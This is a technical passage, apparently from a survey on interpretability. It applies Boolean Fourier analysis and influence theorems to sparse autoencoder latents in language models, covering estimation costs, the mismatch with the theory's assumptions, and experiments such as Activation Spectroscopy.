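Logits have no fixed upper or lower limit, and without such limits the theorem fails even at degree 1. Suppose 16,384 latents each raise the logit difference by 1/128 when on and lower it by 1/128 when off. The logit difference then has variance 1, but each latent's influence is 1/16,384 (about 0.00006), which only meets the averaging bound. With n latents and contributions of 1/√n, the variance stays at 1 while every influence tends to zero, because the extreme values (−128 and 128 in the example) move further apart as latents are added.

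Any particular logit difference has a largest absolute value B over the possible combinations of latents, so a researcher could divide it by B and apply the theorem. Converting back to the original scale gives a guarantee of 0.0000795 · Var(f)^(5/2) / (B³d⁶). Because the denominator contains B³, the guarantee is very small if extreme values are much larger than typical ones.

Converting the logits to a probability keeps the output between 0 and 1 but usually raises its degree. If the logit difference is a sum of separate contributions from each latent, it has degree 1. The probability is a curved function of that sum, so its Fourier expansion generally contains products of many latents. As the contributions grow, the probability approaches a yes/no vote, and a majority vote of n variables, for odd n, has degree n. The theorem requires a single output that is both bounded and low in degree,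 but the logit difference may have no useful bound and the probability usually has a higher degree.

At each input, Turturean's proof gives every variable an allowance, chosen so that flipping any set of variables changes the output by at most the sum of their allowances. For a function f of degree d with values between −1 and 1, the allowances at each input can be chosen to total at most π²d², however many variables there are. For each level t, the proof then takes the yes/no function that records whether f is above t, applies an inequality for yes/no functions that uses these allowances, and adds up the results over all levels. The bound on the output and the low degree are needed only to limit the total allowance. If that total is at most K at every input, some variable has influence at least 0.031 · Var(f)^(5/2) / K³. This result would apply to a logit difference if its allowances had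 a modest total.

Additive logit differences have a simpler and much better guarantee. Let cᵢ be the amount by which latent i raises or lowers the output f, so that its influence is cᵢ², and let B be the sum of all the |cᵢ|. The variance Var(f) = Σ cᵢ² is at most B times the largest |cᵢ|, so some latent has influence at least (Var(f)/B)². For example, if the variance is 4 and B = 10, some latent has influence at least 0.16.

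For logit differences with interactions, a decision tree can again provide the guarantee. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, derive from the 2005 tree theorem an inequality that holds for any real-valued function f. In the notation used here, if a tree of depth D has outputs h of +1 and −1, some variable satisfies

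Infᵢ(f) ≥ (Cov(f, h)/D)²,

where Cov is the covariance. The tree only has to correlate with f, and need not compute it. Suppose a tree of depth 10 sorts the combinations of latents into two equally large halves, and the average logit difference is 2 higher in one half than in the other. The covariance is then 1, and some latent has influence at least 0.01. Flipping that latent changes the logit difference by at least 0.2 in root-mean-square terms. A researcher can fit such a tree to data and measure the covariance, so nobody has to assume in advance that the network is simple.

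The earlier limit on the number of stably influential variables also holds for real-valued outputs if the threshold is a fraction of the variance. At correlation ρ, at most 1/((1 − ρ)τ) variables can have stable influence of τ · Var(f) or more, whatever n is. For ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the earlier limit of 50 tightens to 20 because kρ^(k−1) never exceeds 2.05. With less noise the limit rises, reaching 369 at ρ = 0.99, where one variable in 200 flips. These are only upper limits, and in a parity of all 16,384 latents, no latent has appreciable stable influence at either noise level.

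### The cost of estimating influences

The direct way to estimate a latent's influence is with paired flips. The experimenter draws a random combination of kept and ablated latents, runs the model, flips the one latent and runs the model again. The fraction of pairs in which the answer changes is an estimate of the influence. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at most η with probability 1 − α requires no more than

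ln(2/α) / (2η²)

pairs. For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence this is 18,444 pairs, so 16,384 latents need about 302 million. All latents can share the same starting combinations, which brings the cost to roughly one run per pair. At 1,000 runs a second this would take three and a half days, and the result would describe the value function of a single prompt.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each latent separately. To be 95 per cent sure that all 16,384 estimates are within 0.01, the experimenter must replace α with α/16,384, which raises the number of pairs to 66,965 per latent, or 1.1 billion in total.

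Researchers who only want to find the largest influences need far fewer pairs. A latent with influence 0.1 or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no change in 29 pairs, so a first pass with 29 pairs per latent, or about 475,000 in total, could discard most of the unimportant latents. Zero ablation also reduces the total, because researchers can skip latents that are already off. If 32 latents fire on a token and the experimenter ablates only at that token, testing each with the full 18,444 pairs takes about 590,000 pairs.

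For a real-valued output, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the squared half-difference, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of that quantity's range. If the output is a logit difference that occasionally jumps by a large amount, estimating a latent's influence therefore takes many pairs, because a few rare flips may account for most of that influence.

Noise sensitivity takes much less computation to estimate than influence, because it is one number for the whole function. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,444 pairs, whether there are 32 latents or 16 million.

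Single-variable Fourier coefficients also take relatively few runs to estimate. The coefficient of latent i is the average of f(x) · xᵢ, so the experimenter can run the model once on each combination in a random sample and multiply the output by each latent's +1 or −1 in turn. For a yes/no output, 2 · ln(2n/α)/η² runs are enough to estimate all n coefficients to within η with confidence 1 − α. With 16,384 latents, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 268,000 runs, or less than five minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Estimating a single coefficient would take 74,000 runs.

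Like the Banzhaf value, these coefficients equal the influences only for monotone yes/no functions. For other functions, an influential latent can have a small coefficient because its effects cancel. But for any yes/no function, a latent's influence is at least the absolute value of its coefficient, so a large coefficient proves that the latent is influential.

### Searching for large coefficients

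To find the interactions that the single-variable coefficients miss, a researcher would have to look at larger sets, and 16,384 latents have 134 million pairs alone. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which comes from cryptography, finds every set whose coefficient has an absolute value of at least θ without checking the sets one by one. For a yes/no function it works as follows:

1. Put all 2ⁿ sets of variables into one group. Its weight, the sum of the squared coefficients, is 1.
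2. Take the next variable and split each group into the sets that contain it and the sets that do not.
3. Estimate the weight of each new group. Discard any group with weight below θ², since it cannot contain a coefficient of size θ.
4. Return to step 2 until no variables are left. Each remaining group then contains exactly one set.

The number of groups stays small because their weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/θ² can survive a round.

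Step 3 needs the weight of a group that may contain an astronomical number of sets. Suppose the algorithm has processed the first k variables, and the group consists of all sets whose members among those k are exactly T. Draw random values z for the remaining variables, and two independent sets of values y and y′ for the first k. The weight of the group is the average of

f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · y(T) · y′(T),

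where y(T) is the product of the values in T. To see why, fix z and average f(y, z) · y(T) over y. Only the terms of the Fourier expansion that belong to the group survive, because every other term leaves a product that averages to zero. Since y and y′ are independent, the full expression averages to the square of this result, and by Parseval's theorem the average of that square over z is the sum of the group's squared coefficients.

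For g = C OR (A AND B) and θ = 0.6, the cutoff is θ² = 0.36. Splitting on A gives weight 1/4 to the sets that contain A, which is A's influence, and 3/4 to the rest. The algorithm discards the sets with A because their weight is below the cutoff. Splitting the rest on B gives weight 1/8 to the sets that contain B, which are also discarded, and 5/8 to those that don't. The last split separates C, with weight 9/16, from the constant, with weight 1/16. The search returns only C, whose coefficient is 3/4.

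The weights are estimates, so the cutoff needs a margin. With 16,384 latents and θ = 0.1, reliably separating weights above 0.01 from weights below 0.005 takes about 6 million pairs of runs for each variable, even if all groups in a round share the same sample. The whole search would need about 200 billion runs, or more than six years at 1,000 a second. With 27 or fewer latents, running the model on every combination takes fewer runs than the search and gives all the coefficients exactly.

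The algorithm also works only if the experimenter can choose the inputs, because f(y, z) and f(y′, z) must share the same z. For the value function, the experimenter can do this by ablating chosen latents, but a dataset rarely contains the matching firing patterns needed for the activation-pattern function. Researchers who have run the search on networks used a modified version.

A more basic limitation is that influential variables need not have large coefficients. Suppose 20 latents are grouped into ten pairs, and the output is on when an odd number of pairs have both members on. Flipping a latent changes the output whenever its partner is on, so every latent has influence 1/2. But the function spreads its weight equally over all 2²⁰ sets of latents, so each coefficient has an absolute value of about 0.001, and a search with θ = 0.1 would return nothing.

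### Testing for a junta

If the question is only whether a behaviour depends on few latents, junta testing can answer it without estimating any influences. A junta test must accept any function that depends on at most k variables and, with high probability, reject any function that differs from every such function on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Blais's 2009 test needs on the order of k/ε + k log k evaluations, regardless of the total number of variables n. For k = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 500, times a constant.

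The test first divides the variables at random into blocks. It then draws two random inputs x and y and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one block in which x and y differ must matter, and the test finds one by binary search. It replaces half of the differing blocks in x with their values in y, checks whether the output has changed, and continues with whichever half contains the change. The search ends with two inputs that differ in a single block but have different outputs, which proves that the block contains a relevant variable. The test then keeps x and y equal on that block and looks for another. If it finds more than k relevant blocks, the function cannot be a junta on k variables, and the test rejects it. If enough pairs reveal no new relevant block, the test accepts.

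The same binary search can identify individual latents. Two random combinations of 16,384 latents differ in about 8,192 of them. If the model's answers for the two combinations differ, about 13 more runs find a single latent that changes the answer in some context. The search tends to find latents with higher influence more often, but finding a latent once is little evidence of how often it matters.

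Exact juntas are also a poor model of a network in which almost every latent shifts the logit difference slightly, because each of these latents may change the answer in some rare combination. The test has no guarantee for a function that is only close to a junta, so it may reject a behaviour that 20 latents predict on 99 per cent of inputs. Some measurements suggest that language models can behave much like juntas of their input tokens, but this does not imply that they depend on only a few latents.

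## How far sparse autoencoder latents meet the theory's assumptions

The theory so far assumes that each variable has two values, takes each of them half the time, and is independent of the others, like tosses of a fair coin. SAE latents depart from all three assumptions. They fire at many different strengths, they are off on most tokens, and many of them tend to fire together or to exclude one another. Unequal odds are the easiest to handle, because the definitions of influence and noise carry over to biased coins. Correlation is the hardest, because influence then splits into several quantities that can have completely different values.

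### Two values

The latents active on a single token differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) counted about 21 active latents per activation vector. On average, the strongest accounted for about 49 per cent of the total activation and the second strongest for about 10 per cent, yet losing either counts as one flip of an on/off variable. Inactive latents also differ in their scores. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that among latents that had been active and then dropped out, about 80 per cent had scores near zero and only a few had clearly negative scores.

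How strongly a latent fires can also carry information. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found latents whose activation rises and falls smoothly as the year mentioned in a text changes. Knowing how strongly such a latent fires narrows down the year further than knowing only that it fires.

One way to find out how much a latent's activation strength matters is to train a sparse coder without it. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this for the language model SmolLM2-135M in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. In the binary versions, the TopK rule selects k latents for each token and a further step sets them all to 1. Many latents make sense only when they fire strongly, and the researchers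 hoped to fix this. For example, one continuous latent fired inside Python documentation strings over the top 70% of its activation range, but in all sorts of text below that.

The researchers scored each latent by having a second language model write an explanation of it from sample passages and then use the explanation to predict where the latent would fire. On average, binary latents scored at least as well as continuous ones in every layer and at every k. But binary coders were less accurate. Replacing the real component's output with a coder's output raised the original language model's prediction loss more when the coder was binary than when it was continuous.

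The average score can also mislead, because it gives every latent the same weight however often it fires. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10 per cent. The frequent binary latents tended to have low scores. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by its firing frequency, continuous coders scored slightly higher than binary ones. They suspect that training had moved the information from weak activations into the frequent latents. The effect may depend on the model, since in a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary coders scored higher even with weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on one test and 0.70 to 0.67 on another.

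An ablation experiment in the same work tested how a latent's interpretability relates to the model's dependence on it. The researchers sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by interpretability score into bins with roughly equal numbers of firings. They then set each bin to zero in turn and measured the rise in the model's loss. Almost all bins had nearly the same effect, except for two with very high scores. Over most of the range, then, a latent's score is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

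These results count against ignoring strength in ordinary SAEs, because removing it raised the loss. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) deliberately scores latents only on whether they are on or off, and treats a latent that encodes several concepts in its strength as insufficiently disentangled. That is a reasonable standard for a good dictionary, but strength can still matter to the network.

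Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, avoided very frequent latents by changing the training objective. Their autoencoder also turns every latent into a 0 or a 1, but its training adds penalties for the entropy of the bits, which is low when each bit almost always has the same value, and for the covariance between bits. They compute both over batches of 512 activation vectors. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, 5,464 latents were active often enough to evaluate, compared with 3,417 for a TopK SAE, but their average interpretability score was lower (0.36 against 0.44). The reconstruction error was similar to that of the continuous SAEs.

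In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues grouped the bits and read each group as one binary number, so that a latent could again have several strengths. With four bits per number, the reconstruction error fell by 40 per cent and the number of active latents fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They infer that a continuous attribute, such as a colour, needs several on/off latents. A binary dictionary can therefore preserve much of the information in strength, but an attribute's influence may then be spread over several variables.

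The most favourable evidence for two-valued activations comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). To make small transformers easier to interpret, the OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do the task. These nodes are neurons and individual channels of the network, not SAE latents. The researchers then replaced the activation of every node in the circuit with one of two fitted values, depending on whether it was below or above their midpoint.

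Many circuits still did their task after being binarised, although the results were noisy. Binarising generally worked better in models with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero weights. Some nodes were hard to binarise. For example, in the task of closing nested brackets, one node had three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of some attention channels grew steadily over the length of the text.

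In the bracket circuit, too, the strength of a channel affects the output. One channel's strength represents nesting depth, and the model computes it by averaging over all preceding tokens. In a long list the average shrinks, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then produced it, including in ordinary transformers of similar ability. An on/off description of the channel would not capture the error, because the channel is still on when the model fails.

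Ignoring strength therefore works for some tasks, but researchers need to test it each time, for instance by inserting such a step function and measuring the loss. Ignoring strength is also less of a problem for the value function than for the activation-pattern function. For a fixed input, the value function switches each latent between its actual activation and the replacement value, so a latent's influence reflects how strongly it fires on that input. Partial ablation goes further and treats strength as a matter of degree.

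### Equal odds

In one SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, 64 of 32,768 latents fire on a typical token, so the average latent fires on one token in 512. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens, a threshold still far below half. If every latent fired independently with probability one half, about 16,384 would fire at once. An average over such patterns would be an average over patterns unlike those that real text produces.

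The remedy is to let each variable be on with its own probability p, which mathematicians call a biased bit. The variables remain independent. With on as +1 and off as −1, a biased bit x has mean μ = 2p − 1 and variance σ² = 4p(1 − p). The Fourier expansion uses the standardised variable

φ = (x − μ)/σ

instead of x, and products of these variables instead of products of plain signs. The standardised variables again have mean 0 and mean square 1, so Parseval's theorem still holds. For p = 0.01, φ equals about 9.95 when the latent is on and −0.10 when it is off.

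Influence now has two versions. The pivot probability is the probability that flipping the variable changes the output, as before. The variance version is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S that contain the variable. To see how they are related, fix all the other variables. If variable i is pivotal, the output is +1 or −1 depending on i alone, and its variance is 4p(1 − p). If i is not pivotal, the variance is zero. Averaging over the other variables gives, for outputs of +1 and −1,

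variance version = 4p(1 − p) × pivot probability,

which Heckel and colleagues state in terms of σ². At p = 1/2 the factor is 1, so the two versions agree.

For the earlier function g = C OR (A AND B), C is pivotal unless A and B are both on, and A is pivotal when B is on and C is off. If each variable is on with probability 0.01, C is pivotal with probability 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999 and A with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

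| Variable in g | Probability of being on | Pivot probability | Variance version | Share of inputs on which ablation changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0396 | 1.0% |
| A | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 | 0.01% |

When each variable is equally likely to be on or off, C has three times the influence of A. When the variables are rarely on, C has about a hundred times the influence of A, because A matters only when B is on.

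The two versions measure different effects of a rare latent. The latent is off on 99 per cent of inputs, so most flips switch it on, and the pivot probability mainly describes the effect of adding it. Zero ablation switches the latent off, so it has an effect only where the latent fires. The share of all inputs on which ablation changes the output is p times the pivot probability. The variance version is 4(1 − p) times this share, or about four times the share for a rare latent.

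When latents fire at different rates, pivot probability and the variance version of influence can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose one latent fires on one token in 10,000 and decides the output whenever it fires, while another fires on one token in ten and is pivotal in half of all contexts. Their pivot probabilities are 1 and 0.5, but their variance versions are 0.0004 and 0.18. Pivot probability is more useful for finding a rare trigger, and the variance version is better for explaining how the output varies over ordinary text.

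The noise also needs adjusting, because flipping each of 32,768 latents with probability 0.1 when 32 are on would leave about 3,300 on. The usual solution is to keep each latent's value with probability ρ and otherwise redraw it at its normal firing rate. At ρ = 0.8, about 26 of the 32 active latents stay on and about six others turn on, so the total stays near 32. The formula for noise stability is still Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)², with the biased coefficients.

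### Guarantees for rare variables

Some of the earlier guarantees still hold after this change. If influence means the variance version, the influences still add up to at least Var(f), and the decision-tree inequality of O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio also holds for biased bits. Graham and Grimmett (2005) point out in *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* that the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial holds for monotone functions at every p, with the same constant, if influence means the pivot probability. But the theorem adds little for rare latents. With 16,384 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, and an output that is on half the time, averaging alone guarantees that some latent has a pivot probability of at least 0.015. This is about 25 times the 0.0006 from Kahn, Kalai and Linial when the constant is ignored.

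In the variance version, that theorem and Friedgut's junta theorem both fail for small p. Suppose a function is on when at least one of 16,384 latents fires, and each fires with probability 0.000042, so the output is on half the time. Each latent is pivotal on the half of inputs where no other latent fires, but the variance version is only 0.000085 per latent and 1.39 in total. When each latent fires half the time, Friedgut's theorem implies that a function with such a low total is close to a junta whose size does not depend on the number of latents. In this example, someone who read half the latents would still predict the output wrongly on 21 per cent of inputs, and that error rate persists as the number of latents grows, provided the firing rate falls in proportion.

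The proofs of both theorems rely on the hypercontractive inequality, which limits how extreme a function can remain after averaging over noise. Write Tf for the function whose value at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. At even odds and for ρ up to 1/√3, or about 0.58,

(average of (Tf)⁴)^(1/4) ≤ (average of f²)^(1/2).

The hypercontractive inequality ‖Tf‖₄ ≤ ‖f‖₂, where T redraws each variable with probability 1 − ρ, can fail for a single variable that is rarely on. Let p be the probability that the variable is on, and let f be 1 when it is on and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is then √p. When the variable is on, Tf is at least ρ, so the left-hand side is more than ρ · p^(1/4), and the inequality can hold only if ρ is below p^(1/4). For a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, ρ must be below 0.18, so the noise must redraw more than 80 per cent of the variables on average.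 Keller, Lifshitz and Marcus (2023), in *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions*, use the same one-variable function to explain why the standard theorems fail.

Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021), in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications*, recovered an inequality with a fixed amount of noise, ρ = 1/5, for every p. It applies to global functions, on which no small set of variables has much effect. Checking single variables is not enough to establish this when p is small, so they define a generalised influence for every set. For two variables it is the average square of

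f(both on) − f(only the first on) − f(only the second on) + f(both off),

with the other variables drawn at random.

A function made of pairs shows why this is necessary. Take 6,931 pairs of latents, each latent firing with probability 0.01, and let the output be 1 if both members of at least one pair fire and 0 otherwise. The output is on half the time. A latent is pivotal only if its partner fires and no other pair is complete, which has probability 0.005, but the generalised influence of a pair is 0.5. Someone who flipped latents one at a time would find nothing of note, even though switching on both members of any pair guarantees that the output is on.

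For yes/no functions that are not global, Keevash and colleagues prove a replacement for the Kahn, Kalai and Linial theorem. It depends on a number K, which is p times the sum of all pivot probabilities. If latents are independent, K is the average number of latents that are firing on an input and whose ablation would change the output, so an experimenter can estimate it by zero ablation. If a monotone function is on for a substantial share of inputs, but not nearly all of them, then switching on some set of at most CK latents together raises the probability that the function is on by at least e^(−cK), where C and c are constants. In the example of pairs, K is about 0.69 and any one pair is such a set.

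The result also extends to very rare behaviours, for which the older methods gave almost no information. An inequality credited to Russo and to Kahn and Kalai is easier to apply because it has no unknown constant. If each latent fires with probability p and a monotone output is on with probability q, then K is at least q · log(q)/log(p). Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in a million and the latents behind it each fire on one in a hundred. The ratio of logarithms is 3, so when the behaviour occurs, an average of at least three firing latents are each necessary for it. Under these assumptions, a rare behaviour cannot be so redundant that ablating single latents never affects it.

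These theorems recover a small set of latents that would be effective together, though possibly none of them is influential alone. The latents in the set may also almost never fire together. For example, two independent latents that each fire on one token in 100 fire together on one token in 10,000.

### Independence

The TopK rule always selects k latents, so switching one on or off leaves k + 1 or k − 1 active, which the SAE never produces. But the rule creates only a small dependence between pairs of latents. The calculation in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) implies that if k were 32 and every set of k latents were equally likely, any two latents would fire together about 3 per cent less often than if they were independent.

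Much stronger dependence comes from what the latents represent. Bhalla and colleagues measured it with an Ising model, a model from physics for large numbers of interacting on/off units. It gives the pattern s, with entries +1 for on and −1 for off, a probability proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two latents tend to fire together even after the model has accounted for all the others, and a negative one means that they exclude each other. Independent latents would have Jᵢⱼ = 0 for every pair.

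In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took three latents each for colours, days of the week and temperature. The fitted couplings separated the three groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. Couplings of either sign make sense, because latents that jointly represent a concept fire together, while latents that each respond to a different part of a concept's range, such as one day of the week, rarely fire together.

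Cho and colleagues reduce dependence between latents by penalising covariance during training. Two bits with zero covariance are independent, but three bits can be dependent even when every pair is independent, as when the third is the XOR of the other two.

The extreme case is a pair of latents, U and V, that always fire together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together, so an SAE might well merge them. If it does keep them apart, no input ever shows one without the other. Flipping either of them produces a pattern outside the data, and influence has to be redefined in one of several ways:

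- Conditional influence compares inputs on which the latent fires with inputs on which it doesn't, and takes the difference in the probability of the output.
- Interventional influence starts from a real input, flips only that latent and checks whether the output changes.
- Resampling redraws the latent from the values it takes in the data when all the other latents are as they are now.

The table gives the results for U and V when both fire on 1 per cent of inputs. It also includes the effect of ablating a latent on the inputs where it fires.

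| The output is on if | Conditional influence | Interventional influence | Chance that ablating a firing latent changes the output | Chance of a change under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U fires | 1 for both | U: 1, V: 0 | U: 1, V: 0 | 0 for both |
| U or V fires | 1 for both | 0.99 for both | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| U and V both fire | 1 for both | 0.01 for both | 1 for both | 0 for both |

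All three networks give the same output on every input in the dataset, so their activation-pattern functions agree wherever there is data. Conditional influence needs no intervention, but it assigns V full influence even when V has no effect on the output. Resampling uses only patterns found in the data, but it assigns both latents zero influence even when one of them controls the output. Only an intervention can distinguish the three networks, by testing patterns that never occur naturally. No such tests exist for the activation-pattern function. Activation Spectroscopy, the method of Reing and colleagues, includes a filter for redundant variables.

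The definitions can give very different values even when every pattern is possible. Graham and Grimmett describe variables that share a hidden cause, a probability that is either 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chance. Each variable is independently on with that probability, and the output is on if more than half the variables are on. With many variables, the output almost exactly reveals which probability was chosen. Seeing one variable on makes 2/3 twice as likely as 1/3, and seeing it off does the reverse, so the conditional influence of each variable is about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But flipping a variable changes the output only if the others are evenly split. With 101 variables, the probability of this is about 0.0002, and it shrinks exponentially as variables are added. In a language model, the topic of a text could be a hidden cause for hundreds of latents. Each would then look important in the data,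 though changing any one of them would do almost nothing.

Which theorems apply also depends on this choice. Graham and Grimmett extend the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial to dependent variables, but only for conditional influence. Their example proves that the extension is false for interventional influence. They also assume that the output is monotone, and that switching some variables on never makes another less likely to be on. In an Ising model, the second condition requires every coupling to be zero or positive. Latents that exclude each other, such as those for different days of the week, violate the second condition.

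### When the experimenter draws the masks

The value function meets all three assumptions by design, whatever the data are like, because the experimenter tosses a coin for each unit to decide whether to keep or ablate it. Two latents that always fire together in text are still independent variables here, because the experimenter can ablate either one alone. If 32 latents fire on the input and the experimenter uses zero ablation, then by averaging, at least one of them has an influence of at least 1/32 on a balanced yes/no output.

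The disadvantage of removing latents by coin toss is that it creates states that no text produces. With 32 firing latents, a fair coin removes 16 on average and keeps all 32 in only one of 4.3 billion masks. If one latent accounts for half of the total activation, as is typical in GPT-2, half of all masks remove it.

Biased coins bring the masks closer to the intact model. If the experimenter keeps each latent with probability 0.95, the average mask removes fewer than two of the 32, and 19 per cent of masks remove none. Biased coins also correct the low scores that uniform influence gives to the AND function. When a behaviour needs all nine of its units, each has a pivot probability of 0.004 with fair coins but 0.66 with these biased ones. Since every latent has the same keep probability p, the factor 4p(1 − p) is also the same for all of them, and the pivot probability and the variance version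 give the same ranking. That ranking can change with the keep probability, so reports of influence should include the value used.

Even a single ablation can produce an unnatural state, so no choice of coin removes the problem entirely. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when several latents together trace out a curved structure, such as the cycle of days in a week, changing one of them moves the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. If the output then changes, the cause may be the missing information or a combination of activations that the later layers never received in training.

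## Experiments that compute Fourier spectra over internal units

Researchers have used two approaches to estimate Fourier coefficients over the internal units of trained networks. Reing and colleagues' Activation Spectroscopy analyses the activation-pattern function of one layer and needs only recorded activations and outputs. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX analyse the value function, so the experimenter decides what to mask or ablate. Neither group applied its method to SAE latents, and as of December 2026 no published study appears to have computed the influence of individual latents. The closest experiment measured how strongly latents interact, but not each latent's influence.

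### Activation Spectroscopy

Because Reing and colleagues set the output logit f to zero on every pattern that is missing from the data, the coefficient of a set S of units is

f̂(S) = 2⁻ⁿ · Σ f(x) · x(S), summed over the recorded patterns only.

In all their experiments, each on/off pattern corresponded to a single activation vector, which suggests that binarising lost no information. This correspondence is weak evidence that activation strength can be ignored, because it also occurs whenever a layer has so many units that no two inputs share a pattern.

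A five-variable example shows what zero-filling does. Only four of the 32 possible patterns occur in the data:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | on | +1 |
| on | off | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | on | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | off | on | on | on | +1 |

The output equals X₃ in every row, but so do X₄ and the product X₁X₂, and X₅ is always on. Eight products therefore match the output in every row: X₃, X₄, X₁X₂, X₁X₂X₃X₄, and each of these multiplied by X₅. All eight have a coefficient of 4/32, or 1/8, and the other 24 coefficients are zero. A search for large coefficients would return the product of all five variables alongside X₃, although X₃ alone predicts the output.

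Influence is even less informative here. No two recorded patterns differ in exactly one variable, so flipping any variable in a recorded pattern produces a missing one, where the output is zero. All five variables therefore have the same influence, 1/16, including X₅, which never changes across the recorded patterns. In any layer where no two recorded patterns differ in exactly one unit, every unit has an influence of half the average squared output. Pairs that differ in exactly one unit are likely to be rare in a layer with hundreds of units, so the influences of the zero-filled function would mostly reflect which patterns are missing.

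Reing and colleagues deal with this by adding a redundancy filter to the Goldreich-Levin search. Before the search adds a variable to a set, the filter uses only the recorded patterns to check whether the variable matches any product of variables already in the set. If so, the search rejects it. The number of such products grows exponentially with the size of the set, but the filter can estimate the sum of the variable's squared correlations with them at once, just as the original search estimates the weight of a whole group.

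In the example, the filter rejects X₅ from every set because X₅ is constant. It rejects X₄ from any set containing X₃, and X₃ from any set containing X₁ and X₂. Three of the eight sets remain: {X₃}, {X₄} and {X₁, X₂}. Each is a minimal description of the output, but the data cannot show which of them the network uses.

Reing and colleagues also argue that the search keeps its usual sample guarantees, because sampling only from the data changes the averages by a constant factor. That factor is 2ⁿ divided by the number of recorded patterns, which is about 10²⁴ for 100 units and a million patterns. After rescaling by this factor, the squared coefficients no longer sum to the average squared output on the data. In the example, all eight nonzero coefficients become 1, so their squares sum to 8 instead of 1. The original search relies on the smaller total to limit how many groups it keeps each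 round.

These difficulties come from the missing patterns. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the Goldreich-Levin search to a neural network whose inputs are already bits. The network could be run on any input, so no pattern was missing.

### Tests against known influences

Reing and colleagues first tested their method on a yes/no function of four variables. The function is on if X₃ and X₄ are both on, or if the values never increase or never decrease from X₁ to X₄. X₁ and X₂ each have influence 3/8, and X₃ and X₄ each have 5/8. They built one network that computes the function exactly and trained another to reproduce it. They then made the task harder by adding either one input that was always on or 96 inputs of random noise.

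The experiment compared each method's scores with the true influences using total variation distance, which is 0 when two normalised sets of scores agree and 1 when they do not overlap. Saliency uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path from a baseline input.

| Method | Exact network | Trained network | Constant input added | Noise added, 1,000 samples | Noise added, 50 samples |
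|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Ablation of one input | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |

Using influence as the correct answer favours a method that estimates influence. In this function, all four single-variable coefficients have the same absolute value, 1/8, so the Banzhaf values are equal in size. A method that calculated the Banzhaf values perfectly would still be 0.125 away from the true influences. The table therefore shows that Activation Spectroscopy estimates influence well, but it doesn't show that influence is the best measure of importance.

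The perfect scores also depend on the function. Activation Spectroscopy found only the four largest coefficients, but the other twelve are equal in size and add the same amount, 6/64, to each variable's influence. Spreading the remaining weight evenly is therefore exact for this function, but may not be for others.

It is also unclear how the constant input should be scored. The other methods all rated it as important, often as the most important input, even though it carries no information about the output. But a trained network can use an input that is always on as an additional offset. If it does, switching the input off would change the output, and ablation would be correct to give it a high score.

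### Tests on trained networks

The next experiments used a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When the data contained only zeros and eights, Activation Spectroscopy selected the pixels of the bar in the middle of the eight. For sevens and ones, it selected the top bar of the seven and pixels related to its width and angle. With all ten digits, it mostly selected the outline of each digit. Integrated gradients and saliency selected roughly the same pixels whichever digits were included.

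Reing and colleagues count this as a success for their method because different pixels distinguish different pairs of digits. However, they changed only the dataset and not the network, so the coefficients can change even when the network's computation does not.

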